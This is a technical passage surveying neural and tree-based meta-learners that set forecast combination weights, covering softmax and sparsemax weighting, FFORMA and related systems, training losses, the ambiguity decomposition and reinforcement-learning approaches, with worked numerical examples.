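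### From scores to weights with softmax

The last layer of a neural network can normally output any real number, positive or negative. Suppose it outputs scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for A, B and C. Dividing each score by their total of 1 gives weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. These sum to one, but the combined forecast is 90, below all three base forecasts. With scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the total is zero and the division fails.

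Softmax avoids both problems by exponentiating the scores first. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_M$, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{z_k}}.$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which is always positive, and divides it by the total of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. In the example, the exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 0.607, with a total of 4.974. The weights are 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, and the combined forecast is 107.0. Softmax can produce any set of positive weights that sums to one, because scores of $\ln w_i$ give back the weights $w_i$.

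The ratio of two weights is $w_i/w_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$, so only differences between scores matter. B's score is 0.5 below A's, which makes A's weight 1.65 times B's. Adding 3 to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^3$, but this factor cancels and the weights don't change. Nine scores therefore have only eight degrees of freedom, the same as nine weights that must sum to one.

Equal scores give every forecaster a weight of $1/M$, which is the simple average. A network whose initial scores are all close to zero therefore starts near the simple average and moves away from it only as training changes the scores. This is a convenient starting point because simple averaging does well. A penalty on large scores pulls the weights back towards equality, as the shrinkage methods of the previous section do.

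Some designs divide the scores by a positive number $\tau$, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A low temperature exaggerates the differences and a high one evens them out:

| Temperature | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.346 | 0.210 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the combination approaches selecting a single model, and as the temperature grows without limit, the combination approaches the simple average. A network can produce the same effect by scaling its scores up or down, so a fixed temperature doesn't make any new sets of weights possible. It mainly affects how concentrated the weights are early in training.

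Training also needs to know how the weights respond to a small change in a score. The derivative, which Felici and Sudoso give in an appendix, is

$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial z_j} = w_i(\delta_{ij} - w_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. A forecaster's weight changes with its own score at the rate $w_i(1-w_i)$ and with another forecaster's score at the rate $-w_iw_j$. If A's score rises by 0.1, its weight rises by about 0.025, while B's falls by 0.018 and C's by 0.007. The changes cancel out, so the weights still sum to one, and B loses more than C because it had more to begin with.

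The derivative of a weight with respect to its score is close to zero when the weight is close to 0 or 1. If a forecaster's weight on some kind of series has dropped to 0.001, raising its score by 0.1 adds only about 0.0001 to the weight, and the gradient of the forecasting loss with respect to that score is correspondingly small. If a forecaster's weight falls close to zero early in training, it may therefore take a long time to rise again.

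Softmax gives a positive weight even to a forecaster with a score of zero. Felici and Sudoso's network has a second branch that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each forecaster, estimating whether it belongs in the combination. They multiply the scores by these numbers before applying softmax. This lowers the weight of a forecaster with a positive score, as intended, but it raises a negative score towards zero. In the example, if the second branch outputs 1, 1 and 0, C's score rises from −0.5 to 0 and its weight rises from 0.122 to 0.186, although the output of 0 means C should be left out. The two branches are trained together, and the network can learn to avoid this, for instance by keeping its scores positive, but the formula doesn't prevent it. Subtracting from a forecaster's score instead would always lower its weight.

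### Weights of exactly zero

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. This hardly affects the accuracy of the combined forecast, since a forecaster whose score is 7 below the best gets less than a thousandth of the best one's weight. It does add computing time, because the system can skip a forecaster only if its weight is exactly zero.

In Zou and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, least squares with non-negative weights that sum to one set between 40% and 89% of the weights to exactly zero. With three forecasters, the allowed weights form a triangle, and a different forecaster has zero weight along each edge. When the best unconstrained weights lie outside the triangle, the best allowed ones lie on its boundary, so at least one weight is zero.

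Sparsemax is one of the functions that do the same for a network's scores. It returns the point in the triangle (or its equivalent for more forecasters) closest to the scores. It subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, it subtracts 0.25 and gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The drawback is that a small change in C's score then has no effect, so the network can't learn from this series whether excluding C was a mistake, only from other series where C still has some weight.

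In 2022, Di Gangi built a meta-learner that can set weights to exactly zero. It is a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, that reads the same precomputed series features as FFORMA. Because these features come only from each series' history, the network can set the weights before any base forecaster runs, and the system skips forecasters with zero weight. Felici and Sudoso report that it was less accurate than FFORMA, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the zeros because FFORMA also uses boosted trees instead of a network. Whether the computation saved justifies the lower accuracy depends on the pool, since skipping an automatic ARIMA search on 100,000 series saves a lot of computation and skipping the naive method saves almost none.

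### Networks that allow negative weights

Coscrato, Inácio and Izbicki (2019), in *The NN-Stacking*, trained networks to output weights without using softmax. Stacking means combining the predictions of several models with weights learned from their predictions on held-out data. Breiman proposed a version in 1996 with one fixed set of weights, non-negative and summing to one. Coscrato and colleagues let the weights depend on the input instead, so a model can get more weight where it is accurate. They worked with ordinary regression problems rather than time series, but their method has the same structure as a meta-learner.

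They trained two versions. In the unconstrained one, the network outputs the weights directly. The constrained one is meant to keep both of Breiman's rules. Its network outputs a triangular matrix $\mathbf{L}$, from which they calculate

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^\top\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^\top\mathbf{1}}.$$

This is the general formula for optimal weights from the previous section, with $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^\top$ in place of the inverse covariance matrix. It makes the weights sum to one but doesn't prevent negative weights, so the "constrained" network enforces only the first of these two rules from Breiman. Coscrato and colleagues present a theorem that the formula gives the best weights under both rules, but their proof uses only the sum-to-one rule. The earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8 is a counterexample,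 since its inverse covariance matrix is a valid $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^\top$ and gives weights of −1/3 and 4/3. The formula can produce any set of weights that sums to one, including 5 and −4.

The table shows squared errors on test data for the four datasets they used, with six base models in each pool:

| Dataset | Rows | Best base model | Breiman's fixed weights | Network, sum to one | Network, any weights |
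|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of GPU programs | 241,600 | 30,924 | 30,829 | 18,749 | 11,336 |
| Release year of songs | 515,345 | 87.49 | 87.66 | 82.99 | 95.35 |
| Comments on blog posts | 60,021 | 557 | 594 | 541 | 558 |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 103.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

On the two smaller datasets, the differences between the stacking methods were within the margin of error. On the GPU data, the network with unrestricted weights had by far the smallest error, and many of its weights were outside the range from 0 to 1. On the song data, the same network did worse than gradient boosting, one of the models it was combining.

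The GPU result probably has little to do with choosing between models. If the weights can take any values, the network can turn the base forecasts into almost any number, so it can act as a forecaster itself. An ordinary neural network that predicted the running time directly had an error of 14,596, less than half that of the best base model. Softmax prevents the combining network from doing this because it keeps the forecast within the range of the base forecasts. This reduces accuracy when the base models are poor and training data are plentiful. The freedom to act as a forecaster was much less useful on the songs, where the direct network had an error of 1,596, about 18 times that of gradient boosting.

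Neither network kept the weights non-negative, so these experiments don't test how that rule affects forecast accuracy when the weights depend on the input. Requiring the weights to sum to one helped on one large dataset and hurt on another.

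## How did earlier systems choose or weight forecasting methods?

The oldest automatic procedures for choosing a forecasting method use only the series being forecast, and common software such as R's forecast package still works this way.

### Choosing from one series alone

An information criterion scores how well a model fits the history and adds a penalty for every parameter. Akaike's, the best known, is

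$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. Lower is better. Suppose that adding a trend to a model takes two more parameters and raises $\ln L$ by 1.5. The AIC goes up by 4 − 3 = 1, so the procedure leaves the trend out. Short series need a larger penalty, and a corrected version adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ for $n$ observations. A model with five parameters and 13 observations, the length of the shortest yearly series in M4, pays an extra 8.6.

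An information criterion needs no held-out data, which matters when there are only 13 observations. However, it can only compare models whose likelihoods are calculated on the same numbers. ARIMA usually calculates its likelihood on month-to-month changes and exponential smoothing on the series itself, so their AIC values aren't comparable. A varied pool will also contain methods that have no likelihood.

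A hold-out test works for any forecasting method. Each method forecasts the end of the series from the earlier data, and the one with the smallest error is chosen. This takes a lot of computing. *FFORMPP* (Talagala, Li and Kang, 2019) reports that R's automatic ARIMA search took 448 seconds for 100 monthly M4 series. At that rate, ARIMA alone would take about 60 hours for all 48,000 monthly series.

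Luck also has a large effect on which forecaster wins a short test. In the earlier example, two forecasters had errors with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the errors are normal and independent from month to month, the noisier forecaster has the smaller squared error over six held-out months 31% of the time.

### Hand-written rules

In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) analysed how five forecasting experts reasoned about series and condensed this into a program of 99 rules. The rules used the features of a series to combine four forecasts, from a random walk (which repeats the last value), a regression, and two versions of exponential smoothing that continue a trend. For example, a rule might move weight to the random walk when the recent trend contradicts the long-run one. The program could therefore set different weights for each series,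 but those weights were not estimated from data.

Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, reported that the rules' error was a third lower than that of equal weights under ideal conditions, which included a strong trend and a long horizon. Under other conditions, the rules neither helped nor hurt. This makes sense, because a random walk and a trend method give very different forecasts after several years of strong growth, so the choice between them matters a lot. On a flat series, all four forecasts are nearly the same.

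The rules are hard to obtain. Prudêncio, de Souto and Ludermir point out in *Selecting Machine Learning Algorithms Using the Ranking Meta-Learning Approach* that good forecasting experts are expensive and not always available, and that the problem gets worse with more complex models. Adding a fifth method to the pool would also mean consulting the experts again.

### Learning which method to pick

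The alternative is to learn the rules from series on which the methods have already been tested. In *Meta-learning approaches to selecting time series models* (2004), Prudêncio and Ludermir used 99 series to train a decision tree to choose between two methods. The tree sorts series by a sequence of tests on their features. According to Ma and Fildes, the tree's choices were more accurate on average than using either method for every series.

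In a second study, Prudêncio and Ludermir ranked three methods on series from the M3 competition. They used an approach called NOEMON, which trains a classifier for each pair of methods to predict which will do better. The predicted winner of each pair gets a point, and the points determine the ranking.

Several later systems moved from picking one method towards weighting several, including two that Ma and Fildes describe. Wang, Smith-Miles and Hyndman (2009) learned selection rules from 315 series and found that weights derived from those rules did better than a single method. Lemke and Gabrys (2010) worked with 222 series and combined methods according to their predicted ranks, which was more accurate than using one method for all of the series.

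Kück, Crone and Freitag (2016) used a neural network to select a method and changed its inputs to include the errors that a set of common methods had made on the series. These inputs gave promising results. A plain hold-out test always picks the method with the lowest recent error, whereas the network can learn how much to rely on those errors. But the study had only 78 series for training, or about 11 for each of the seven methods, and 33 for testing.

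FFORMS (Feature-based FORecast Model Selection) used more data. In *Meta-learning how to forecast time series*, Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018) trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees each grown on a random part of the data. FFORMS selects the method that most of the trees choose, using 25 features for non-seasonal series and 30 for seasonal ones. Ma and Fildes count nine methods in its pool, while the overview in *FFORMPP* gives nine for yearly data and 14 for quarterly and monthly data.

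FFORMS was trained on the 1,001 series of the first M competition and tested on the 3,003 series of the third, and then vice versa. Standard models fitted to the real series were used to simulate more training series. The forecasts were about as accurate as those of common automatic procedures. The main advantage was speed, since only the selected method has to run on a new series.

### Why "best method" is a poor thing to predict

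FFORMS learns from labels that name the method with the smallest error on each series, so the labels omit how much worse the other methods were. In an example from *FFORMPP*, a random walk has an error of 1.31, a random walk with drift 1.30, and a white noise model, which forecasts the mean of the series, 3.4. The label is 0, 1, 0, so the random walk gets the same 0 as white noise, although its error is only 0.01 above the lowest.

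Training a classifier on such labels penalizes harmless mistakes as heavily as serious ones. Many of the labels are also close to random. If the noisier of two forecasters wins 31% of short tests, then about 31% of the labels name the wrong method, and training still fits the classifier to them.

Labels that record only the best method for each series also leave out methods that are reliably good but rarely the best. Suppose method A's error is 1 on half of all series and 3 on the other half, method B's is the reverse, and method C's is always 1.2. If the features can't distinguish the two halves, the classifier will pick A or B, with an average error of 2, and never C, because C is not the best method for any series.

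Using the forest's votes as weights doesn't solve this, since C would get no votes. Talagala, Li and Kang report that weighting by votes didn't improve FFORMS overall and made its forecasts worse for some series. They attribute this to the labels, which push most weights close to 0 or 1.

### FFORMA step by step

FFORMA keeps the features and the trees but trains on the size of each method's error instead of a label. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, describes the version used in the M4 competition.

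The training data come from the M4 series themselves. The procedure cuts the end off each history and fits nine methods from R's forecast package to the rest:

- automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the theta method
- TBATS, which handles complicated seasonal patterns
- a small neural network that reads recent values
- a method that removes the seasonal pattern and then predicts from recent values
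- the naive method, the seasonal naive method and a random walk with drift

If a method fails, for instance because the series is constant, the seasonal naive forecast replaces it. Comparing each method's forecasts with the hidden values then gives its OWA for each series.

Next comes a list of 42 features for each shortened history. Some are simple, such as its length or how often it crosses its median. Others measure how strongly neighbouring values are correlated, or what smoothing parameter an exponential smoothing model would choose. Several depend on splitting the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. The strength of the trend, for example, is

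$$\max\left[0,\; 1-\frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(z)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the remainder and $z$ is the series without its seasonal pattern. If the variances are 2 and 10, the trend strength is 0.8. Features that make no sense for a series, such as seasonal correlation in yearly data, get the value 0.

The meta-learner is XGBoost, which adds small corrections to its output one round of trees at a time. It turns the 42 features into nine scores, and softmax turns these into weights. For one series the training loss is

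$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the OWA of method $i$. This is the error that would result on average from picking one method at random with probabilities $w_i$. XGBoost needs to know how the loss responds to each score, and the softmax derivative from the previous section gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = w_i(\epsilon_i - \mathcal{L}).$$

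Scores therefore rise for methods with errors below the current weighted average and fall for the others. Here is the earlier example again, starting from equal weights and taking one gradient step of size 1:

| | Random walk | With drift | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.31 | 1.30 | 3.40 |
| "Best method" label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in score | +0.231 | +0.234 | −0.466 |
| New weight | 0.400 | 0.401 | 0.199 |

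The weights of the two nearly tied methods each rise by about 20%, and the weight of white noise falls by about 40%. A series has a larger effect on the scores when the nine methods differ more in accuracy, and no effect when they all do equally well. The loss adds up the methods' separate errors, so it does not reflect errors cancelling out in the combined forecast, which Ma and Fildes list as a drawback.

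Montero-Manso tuned the trees with ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the series and tests on the rest. The final model used 94 rounds and trees up to 14 questions deep. Other settings scored very slightly better, but Montero-Manso considered the chosen settings less likely to overfit.

To produce the real forecasts, FFORMA recalculates the features from the full history and passes them to the trained model. Each method has one weight for the whole horizon. Finally, FFORMA replaces negative forecasts with zero.

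FFORMA came second in M4 for both point forecasts and prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. It used a simpler method for the intervals, combining the widths from three of the nine methods with weights that depended on how far ahead the forecast was but were the same for all series.

*Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) describes a 2022 version of FFORMA that replaces the features with measures of how much the base forecasts differ from each other. The FFORMA software from Montero-Manso and colleagues can also be trained to select one method instead of averaging.

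### Predicting every method's error

FFORMA has to run all nine methods on every new series. FFORMPP, the third system in this family, predicts each method's MASE from the features alone and runs only the four methods with the lowest predicted error. It then takes the median of their forecasts (the average of the middle two). On M4 this gave a MASE of 1.57, compared with 1.75 for the top-ranked method alone.

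The prediction model is a regression with a linear part, a part that lets each feature's effect follow a curve, and a part that captures interactions between features. The model predicts the errors of all methods jointly. Talagala, Li and Kang trained it on series from the first and third M competitions plus 10,000 simulated series for each frequency. The weekly, daily and hourly training series were all simulated.

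Adding simulated series to the 2,045 real ones reduced the model's MASE on monthly data from 1.47 to 0.89, while ordinary linear regression improved only from 1.12 to 1.05. The more flexible model was therefore worse than linear regression with two thousand training examples but better with twelve thousand, which is a reason to be careful about training a neural network on a small meta-training set.

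FFORMPP's rankings didn't vary much between series. Of the 23,000 yearly series, 10,391 got the same four methods: ARIMA, exponential smoothing, theta and the random walk with drift. For these series FFORMPP amounts to a fixed combination of four good methods.

The savings in computing time are also smaller than the reported time suggests. Talagala, Li and Kang report 190 seconds for FFORMPP on 100 monthly series, but they report 448 seconds for the ARIMA search alone, and FFORMPP selects ARIMA for 89% of monthly series. The 190 seconds therefore can't include all of the fitting. Multiplying each method's time by how often FFORMPP selects it gives about 536 seconds, which is about a fifth less than the 666 seconds for running the whole monthly pool.

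Ma and Fildes describe a system in which Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2017) used random forests to predict the absolute error of each of nine forecasters, then set the weights directly from those predictions. The system was tested on 14 series. Its weights can change over time, so a forecaster can get more weight in the periods that suit it.

There are several ways to turn predicted errors into weights. For errors of 1.31, 1.30 and 3.4, weights proportional to one over the error are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, while applying softmax to the negative errors gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The predicted errors don't show which weighting is better or whether two methods miss in the same direction. Training the weights to minimize the error of the combined forecast addresses both problems.

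### Early neural networks for combining

The idea of a network that outputs weights is older than most of these systems. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues introduced the mixture of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Several expert networks each produce an answer, and a separate gating network reads the same input and outputs softmax weights for those answers. The experts and the gate learn at the same time. Puma Villanueva, in a thesis on time series prediction, describes each expert as devoted to a part of the problem.

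Jacobs and colleagues compared ways of training the system. If the loss is the squared error of the combined answer, every expert adjusts to make up for what the others get wrong, so they all end up involved in every case. Their alternative was to weight the experts' separate errors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,(y-\hat{y}_i)^2,$$

which makes the experts compete. The one with the largest weight on an example learns most from it, improves on similar examples and gets still more weight there. They then refined this into a version based on likelihood that trained better.

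FFORMA's loss has the same form, with OWA in place of the squared error. But FFORMA's base forecasters are fixed, so training changes only the weights. ARIMA, for example, doesn't get better at forecasting short seasonal series when it gets a large weight on them. In FFORMA, the form of loss that encouraged specialization in 1991 therefore only favours whichever method is already best.

Donaldson and Kamstra (1996), in *Forecast Combining with Neural Networks*, combined fixed forecasts of stock market volatility in the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain. Their network took the forecasts as inputs and output the combined forecast directly. It generally had a lower squared error on new data than linear combinations. Because it didn't output weights, its result could fall outside the range of the base forecasts. It learned from one market's history at a time, so it needed a long series,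 which daily stock prices provide.

*Using Machine Learning Techniques to Combine Forecasting Methods* (Prudêncio and Ludermir, 2004) describes the early system most similar to today's. Its neural network used the features of a series to set the weights for two widely used forecasting methods. Prudêncio and Ludermir reported accurate forecasts and continued this work in *A Machine Learning Approach to Define Weights for Linear Combination of Forecasts* (2006). A weighted average of two forecasts has only one free weight, while an average of nine has eight, and learning that many took collections of series as large as M4.

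## How is the network trained to output weights?

Researchers turn a collection of series into a meta-training set by forecasting values they already know. They then train the network to perform well on those forecasts, and the main design decision is how to measure performance.

### Building the meta-training set

For the earlier monthly series with 120 observations and a horizon of 18, Felici and Sudoso would set aside months 103 to 120 for the final test. They would fit the base forecasters to months 1 to 84 and use them to forecast months 85 to 102. The stored example holds the 84 months of history, plus the forecasts and outcomes for the next 18 months.

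This gives one example per series and uses up a lot of each history. The shortest yearly series in M4 have 13 observations before the test period, so hiding six leaves seven for fitting nine methods. A method with many parameters will probably do worse with seven observations than with 13, so the network may learn to give that method too little weight for forecasts that use the full history.

Ma and Fildes avoided this mismatch with a rolling window. They had 153 weeks of supermarket sales and used a 55-week window, fitting the base forecasters to its first 48 weeks and testing them on the last seven. They moved the window forward seven weeks at a time, which gave 15 positions. They trained the network on the first eight positions, chose its settings on the next two and kept the last five for the final test. The base forecasters always have 48 weeks of history, and the training outcomes come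 from eight different periods, so one unusual month has less influence on the weights.

Felici and Sudoso chose their settings on a separate group of series instead. This catches a network that has memorized particular series, but if all the series cover the same dates, it misses one that has learned the quirks of that period.

### Why the stored forecasts must be real forecasts

The hold-out is needed because flexible methods fit the noise in the history as well as the pattern. Storing fitted values, which are a method's estimates for the same data it was fitted to, would be simpler, but a curve with 12 parameters can pass exactly through 12 observations, making all its fitted errors zero. A network trained on those errors would give the curve all the weight, even though its real forecasts could be terrible.

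This problem also occurs in less extreme cases. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) note in *The Simulacrum* that on many benchmark datasets, neural networks fit the past less closely than ARIMA or exponential smoothing but forecast new data better. Ranking these methods by fitted error would put them in the wrong order.

Fitted values are also usually forecasts of only one step ahead. On a series that grows by 2 every month, the naive method is off by 2 one month ahead and by 36 eighteen months ahead. A network trained on one-step errors would give the naive method too much weight in long forecasts.

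Base forecasters that learn from many series at once need the same care. Ma and Fildes's pool includes a random forest fitted to all products together, and they refitted it for every window position using only the first 48 weeks. They also multiplied each method's forecasts by a constant between 0.98 and 1.04 to remove its average bias, because softmax weights can't remove a bias that all the methods share.

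### Three possible targets

One option is to train the network to name the best method for each series. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} l_i \ln w_i,$$

where $l_i$ is 1 for the method with the smallest error and 0 for the rest. In the running example, the scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 gave A, B and C weights of 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. B was the most accurate, so the loss is −ln 0.331, or 1.10. Raising B's weight to 0.9 would cut it to 0.11. Ma and Fildes trained one of their networks this way and used only the method with the highest probability. Cawood and van Zyl built a network called FFORMA-N that uses all the probabilities as combination weights.

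For a group of series that the network can't tell apart, cross-entropy is lowest when each method's weight equals the share of series on which it is the most accurate. These shares can be poor weights. In Ma and Fildes's data, exponential smoothing had the highest average error of the nine methods, about 17% above that of gradient boosting, yet it was the best method more often than any other. This can happen when a method differs from the rest of the pool, because similar methods split the wins among themselves.

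A second option is to train the network to predict each method's error. Ma and Fildes did this with a squared-error loss, then set the weights by applying softmax to the negative predicted errors. These weights depend on the units of the data. With perfect predictions of the errors in the running example (12, 2 and 18), B would get more than 99.99% of the weight. If the shop recorded sales in tens, the errors would be 1.2, 0.2 and 1.8, and B would get 64%. Dividing each error by the typical size of the series would avoid this dependence, but their formula uses raw errors.

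The remaining option is to minimize the error of the combined forecast. Ma and Fildes got their most accurate forecasts with this target.

### FFORMA's loss favours a single method

FFORMA minimizes a weighted sum of the methods' separate errors, not the error of the combined forecast. Cawood and van Zyl give the formula described earlier, $\sum_i w_i\epsilon_i$ added up over all series, where $\epsilon_i$ is the error of method $i$. Montero-Manso and colleagues describe the goal as minimizing the average loss "obtained from a weighted forecast combination", which can be read as the error of the combined forecast, and Felici and Sudoso describe it both ways in the same paper.

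For one series, this loss is linear in the weights. Moving 0.1 of the weight from A to B changes the loss by $0.1(\epsilon_B-\epsilon_A)$, whatever the other weights are. A linear function over the triangle of allowed weights is smallest at a corner, where one method has all the weight. (If two methods tie for the smallest error, any mix of them does equally well.) A sum of linear functions is also linear, so for a group of series that the meta-learner can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the method with the smallest average error.

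FFORMA's loss is therefore an objective for model selection. FFORMA still produces combinations because training starts from equal weights and stops before one method has all the weight. The loss is still a better selection objective than cross-entropy. In the earlier example of a method that is reliably good but never the best, cross-entropy would give that method no weight, while FFORMA's loss would choose it.

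### The ambiguity decomposition

For squared errors, there is an exact formula for what FFORMA's kind of loss leaves out. Write $\hat{y}$ for the combined forecast and split each method's error into its distance from the combination and the combination's own error:

$$\sum_i w_i(\hat{y}_i-y)^2=\sum_i w_i(\hat{y}_i-\hat{y})^2+2(\hat{y}-y)\sum_i w_i(\hat{y}_i-\hat{y})+(\hat{y}-y)^2.$$

The middle term is zero, because the weights sum to one and $\hat{y}$ is the weighted average of the $\hat{y}_i$. Rearranging gives

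$$(\hat{y}-y)^2=\sum_i w_i(\hat{y}_i-y)^2-\sum_i w_i(\hat{y}_i-\hat{y})^2.$$

This is the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 for groups of neural networks. The squared error of the combination equals the average squared error of the methods minus the ambiguity, which measures how much the methods disagree. With non-negative weights the ambiguity can't be negative, so a convex combination never has a larger squared error than its methods have on average.

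In the running example, the softmax weights give a combined forecast of 106.97. The true value is 112, so the squared error is 25.3. The methods' own squared errors are 144, 4 and 324, and their weighted average is 119.5. Subtracting the ambiguity, 94.3, from this average gives the combined forecast's squared error, allowing for rounding. A loss that adds up the methods' weighted squared errors includes only the 119.5 and omits the ambiguity.

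M4's measures, however, use absolute errors. If every forecast is below the outcome, the absolute error of the combination is exactly the weighted average of the separate absolute errors, so the two objectives and their gradients are identical. They differ only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. As calculated earlier, this happens about 20% of the time for two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. In a pool of similar methods, training on the combined absolute error may therefore make little difference.

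With sMAPE, a combination can have a higher error than its members do on average. If the outcome is 100 and the forecasts are 100 and 300, their sMAPEs are 0% and 100%, which average 50%. The simple average of the forecasts is 200, and its sMAPE is 67%.

### How each loss changes the scores

Training adjusts each score in the direction that lowers the loss, so it needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each score. Applying the softmax derivative given earlier to the squared error of the combined forecast gives

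$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}(\hat{y}-y)^2=2(\hat{y}-y)\,w_j(\hat{y}_j-\hat{y}).$$

When the loss is the weighted sum of the methods' separate squared errors, the gradient has the form given earlier for FFORMA, $w_j(\epsilon_j-\mathcal{L})$, where $\epsilon_j$ is now method $j$'s squared error and $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted average of these errors.

A positive gradient means that training lowers the score.

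| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Weight | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Squared error | 144 | 4 | 324 |
| Gradient, error of the combined forecast | +38.3 | −10.1 | −28.2 |
| Gradient, separate errors | +13.4 | −38.3 | +24.9 |

The two losses move C's score in opposite directions. The combined forecast of 107 is too low, so the combined-forecast loss raises the score of C, which forecasts 130. But C has the largest error of the three, so the separate-error loss lowers its score. After one step of 0.01 times the gradient, the combined-forecast loss moves the forecast to 109.5, and the separate-error loss moves it to 107.3. If training continued on this series alone, the forecast would approach 112 with the combined-forecast loss and 110 with the separate-error loss.

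One series is weak evidence that C deserves more weight, because C may have offset A's error by luck. Training averages the gradients over many series, so C's score rises for a given kind of series only if C repeatedly offsets the other forecasts' errors on that kind of series.

The gradients then pass back through the network's layers to its parameters by backpropagation. They stop at the base forecasts, which are fixed numbers. Felici and Sudoso updated the parameters after every 64 series and stopped training early to avoid overfitting. Training took two to six minutes per frequency on a laptop. Ma and Fildes used batches of 4,096 and found that 50 passes through the data were enough, each taking 10 to 30 seconds on a graphics processor.

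### Putting series on the same scale

A miss of 10% is 2 units on a series at 20 and 2,000 units on a series at 20,000. With plain squared errors, the large series would have a million times as much influence on the network. Ma and Fildes therefore divide each series' squared error by the average squared error of the pool:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\big(\hat{y}_{h}^{(n)}-y_{h}^{(n)}\big)^2}{S_n},\qquad S_n=\frac{1}{MH}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{h}\big(\hat{y}_{i,h}^{(n)}-y_{h}^{(n)}\big)^2.$$

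Felici and Sudoso use absolute errors and divide by the error of the simple average, $\bar{y}$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{h}\big|\hat{y}_{h}^{(n)}-y_{h}^{(n)}\big|}{\sum_{h}\big|\bar{y}_{h}^{(n)}-y_{h}^{(n)}\big|}.$$

A value of 1 for a series means that the network's combination was as accurate as the simple average.

Neither denominator depends on the weights the network outputs, so scaling changes how much each series counts but not which weights are best for a single series. In the running example, the pool's average squared error is 157.3, so Ma and Fildes's loss is 25.3/157.3, or 0.16. The simple average missed by 1.33, so Felici and Sudoso's loss is 5.03/1.33, or 3.77.

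With convex weights, Ma and Fildes's ratio can't exceed the number of methods in the pool. Felici and Sudoso's has no upper limit, so a series on which the simple average was almost exactly right can have a very large effect on training. This is less likely with 18 monthly forecasts than with six yearly ones, because the average has to be almost exactly right over the whole horizon. Felici and Sudoso's loss does, however, directly compare the network's combination with the simple average, which the network is supposed to improve on.

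### Adding labels for diversity

Felici and Sudoso train the second branch of their network, which estimates whether each method belongs in the combination, with an additional loss. They first create the labels by solving a small optimization problem for each series:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{v}-\alpha\,\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{c},\qquad \sum_i v_i=1,\quad v_i\ge 0.$$

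Here $\mathbf{Q}$ contains the correlations between the methods' errors over the hidden horizon, $\mathbf{c}$ contains their accuracies, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A method scores well if it is accurate and its errors differ from those of the others. Each method gets the label 1 if its $v_i$ reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. On M4, the threshold was between 1/9 and 1.5/9.

The total loss is the combined-forecast loss plus $\lambda$ times a cross-entropy loss for these labels. Felici and Sudoso chose $\lambda$ on held-out series and got 1 for yearly, 2 for quarterly and 5 for monthly data.

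The labels add no new data, since they come from the same forecasts and outcomes as the main loss. The main loss also already falls when forecast errors offset each other. The labels may still reduce overfitting, and Felici and Sudoso describe the second branch as a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting noise.

Correlation is also an imperfect measure of whether errors offset each other. If one method has errors of 10, 11 and 12 and another has errors of −12, −11 and −10, their errors have a correlation of 1, yet averaging the two forecasts leaves errors of −1, 0 and 1. For yearly series, each correlation is calculated from just six errors.

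### Training by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Model Combination for Time Series Forecasting* (Fu, Wu and Boulet, 2022) treats the combination weights as the action. Its system, RLMC, takes the recent history of a series and the latest errors of the base models as input, and outputs weights through softmax. The reward depends on the combined forecast's sMAPE and on how the forecast ranks against the base models.

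RLMC trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor outputs the weights. The critic learns to predict the reward from the weights and the state of the series, and the actor learns to output weights that raise this prediction.

Reinforcement learning is mainly useful when actions change what happens next, as a move does in chess. Fu and colleagues point out that the weights don't affect the future of the series. The training set contains every base forecast and outcome, so the error of any set of weights and its gradient can be computed directly. The critic only approximates this gradient, but it also works for rewards without a useful gradient, such as a rank.

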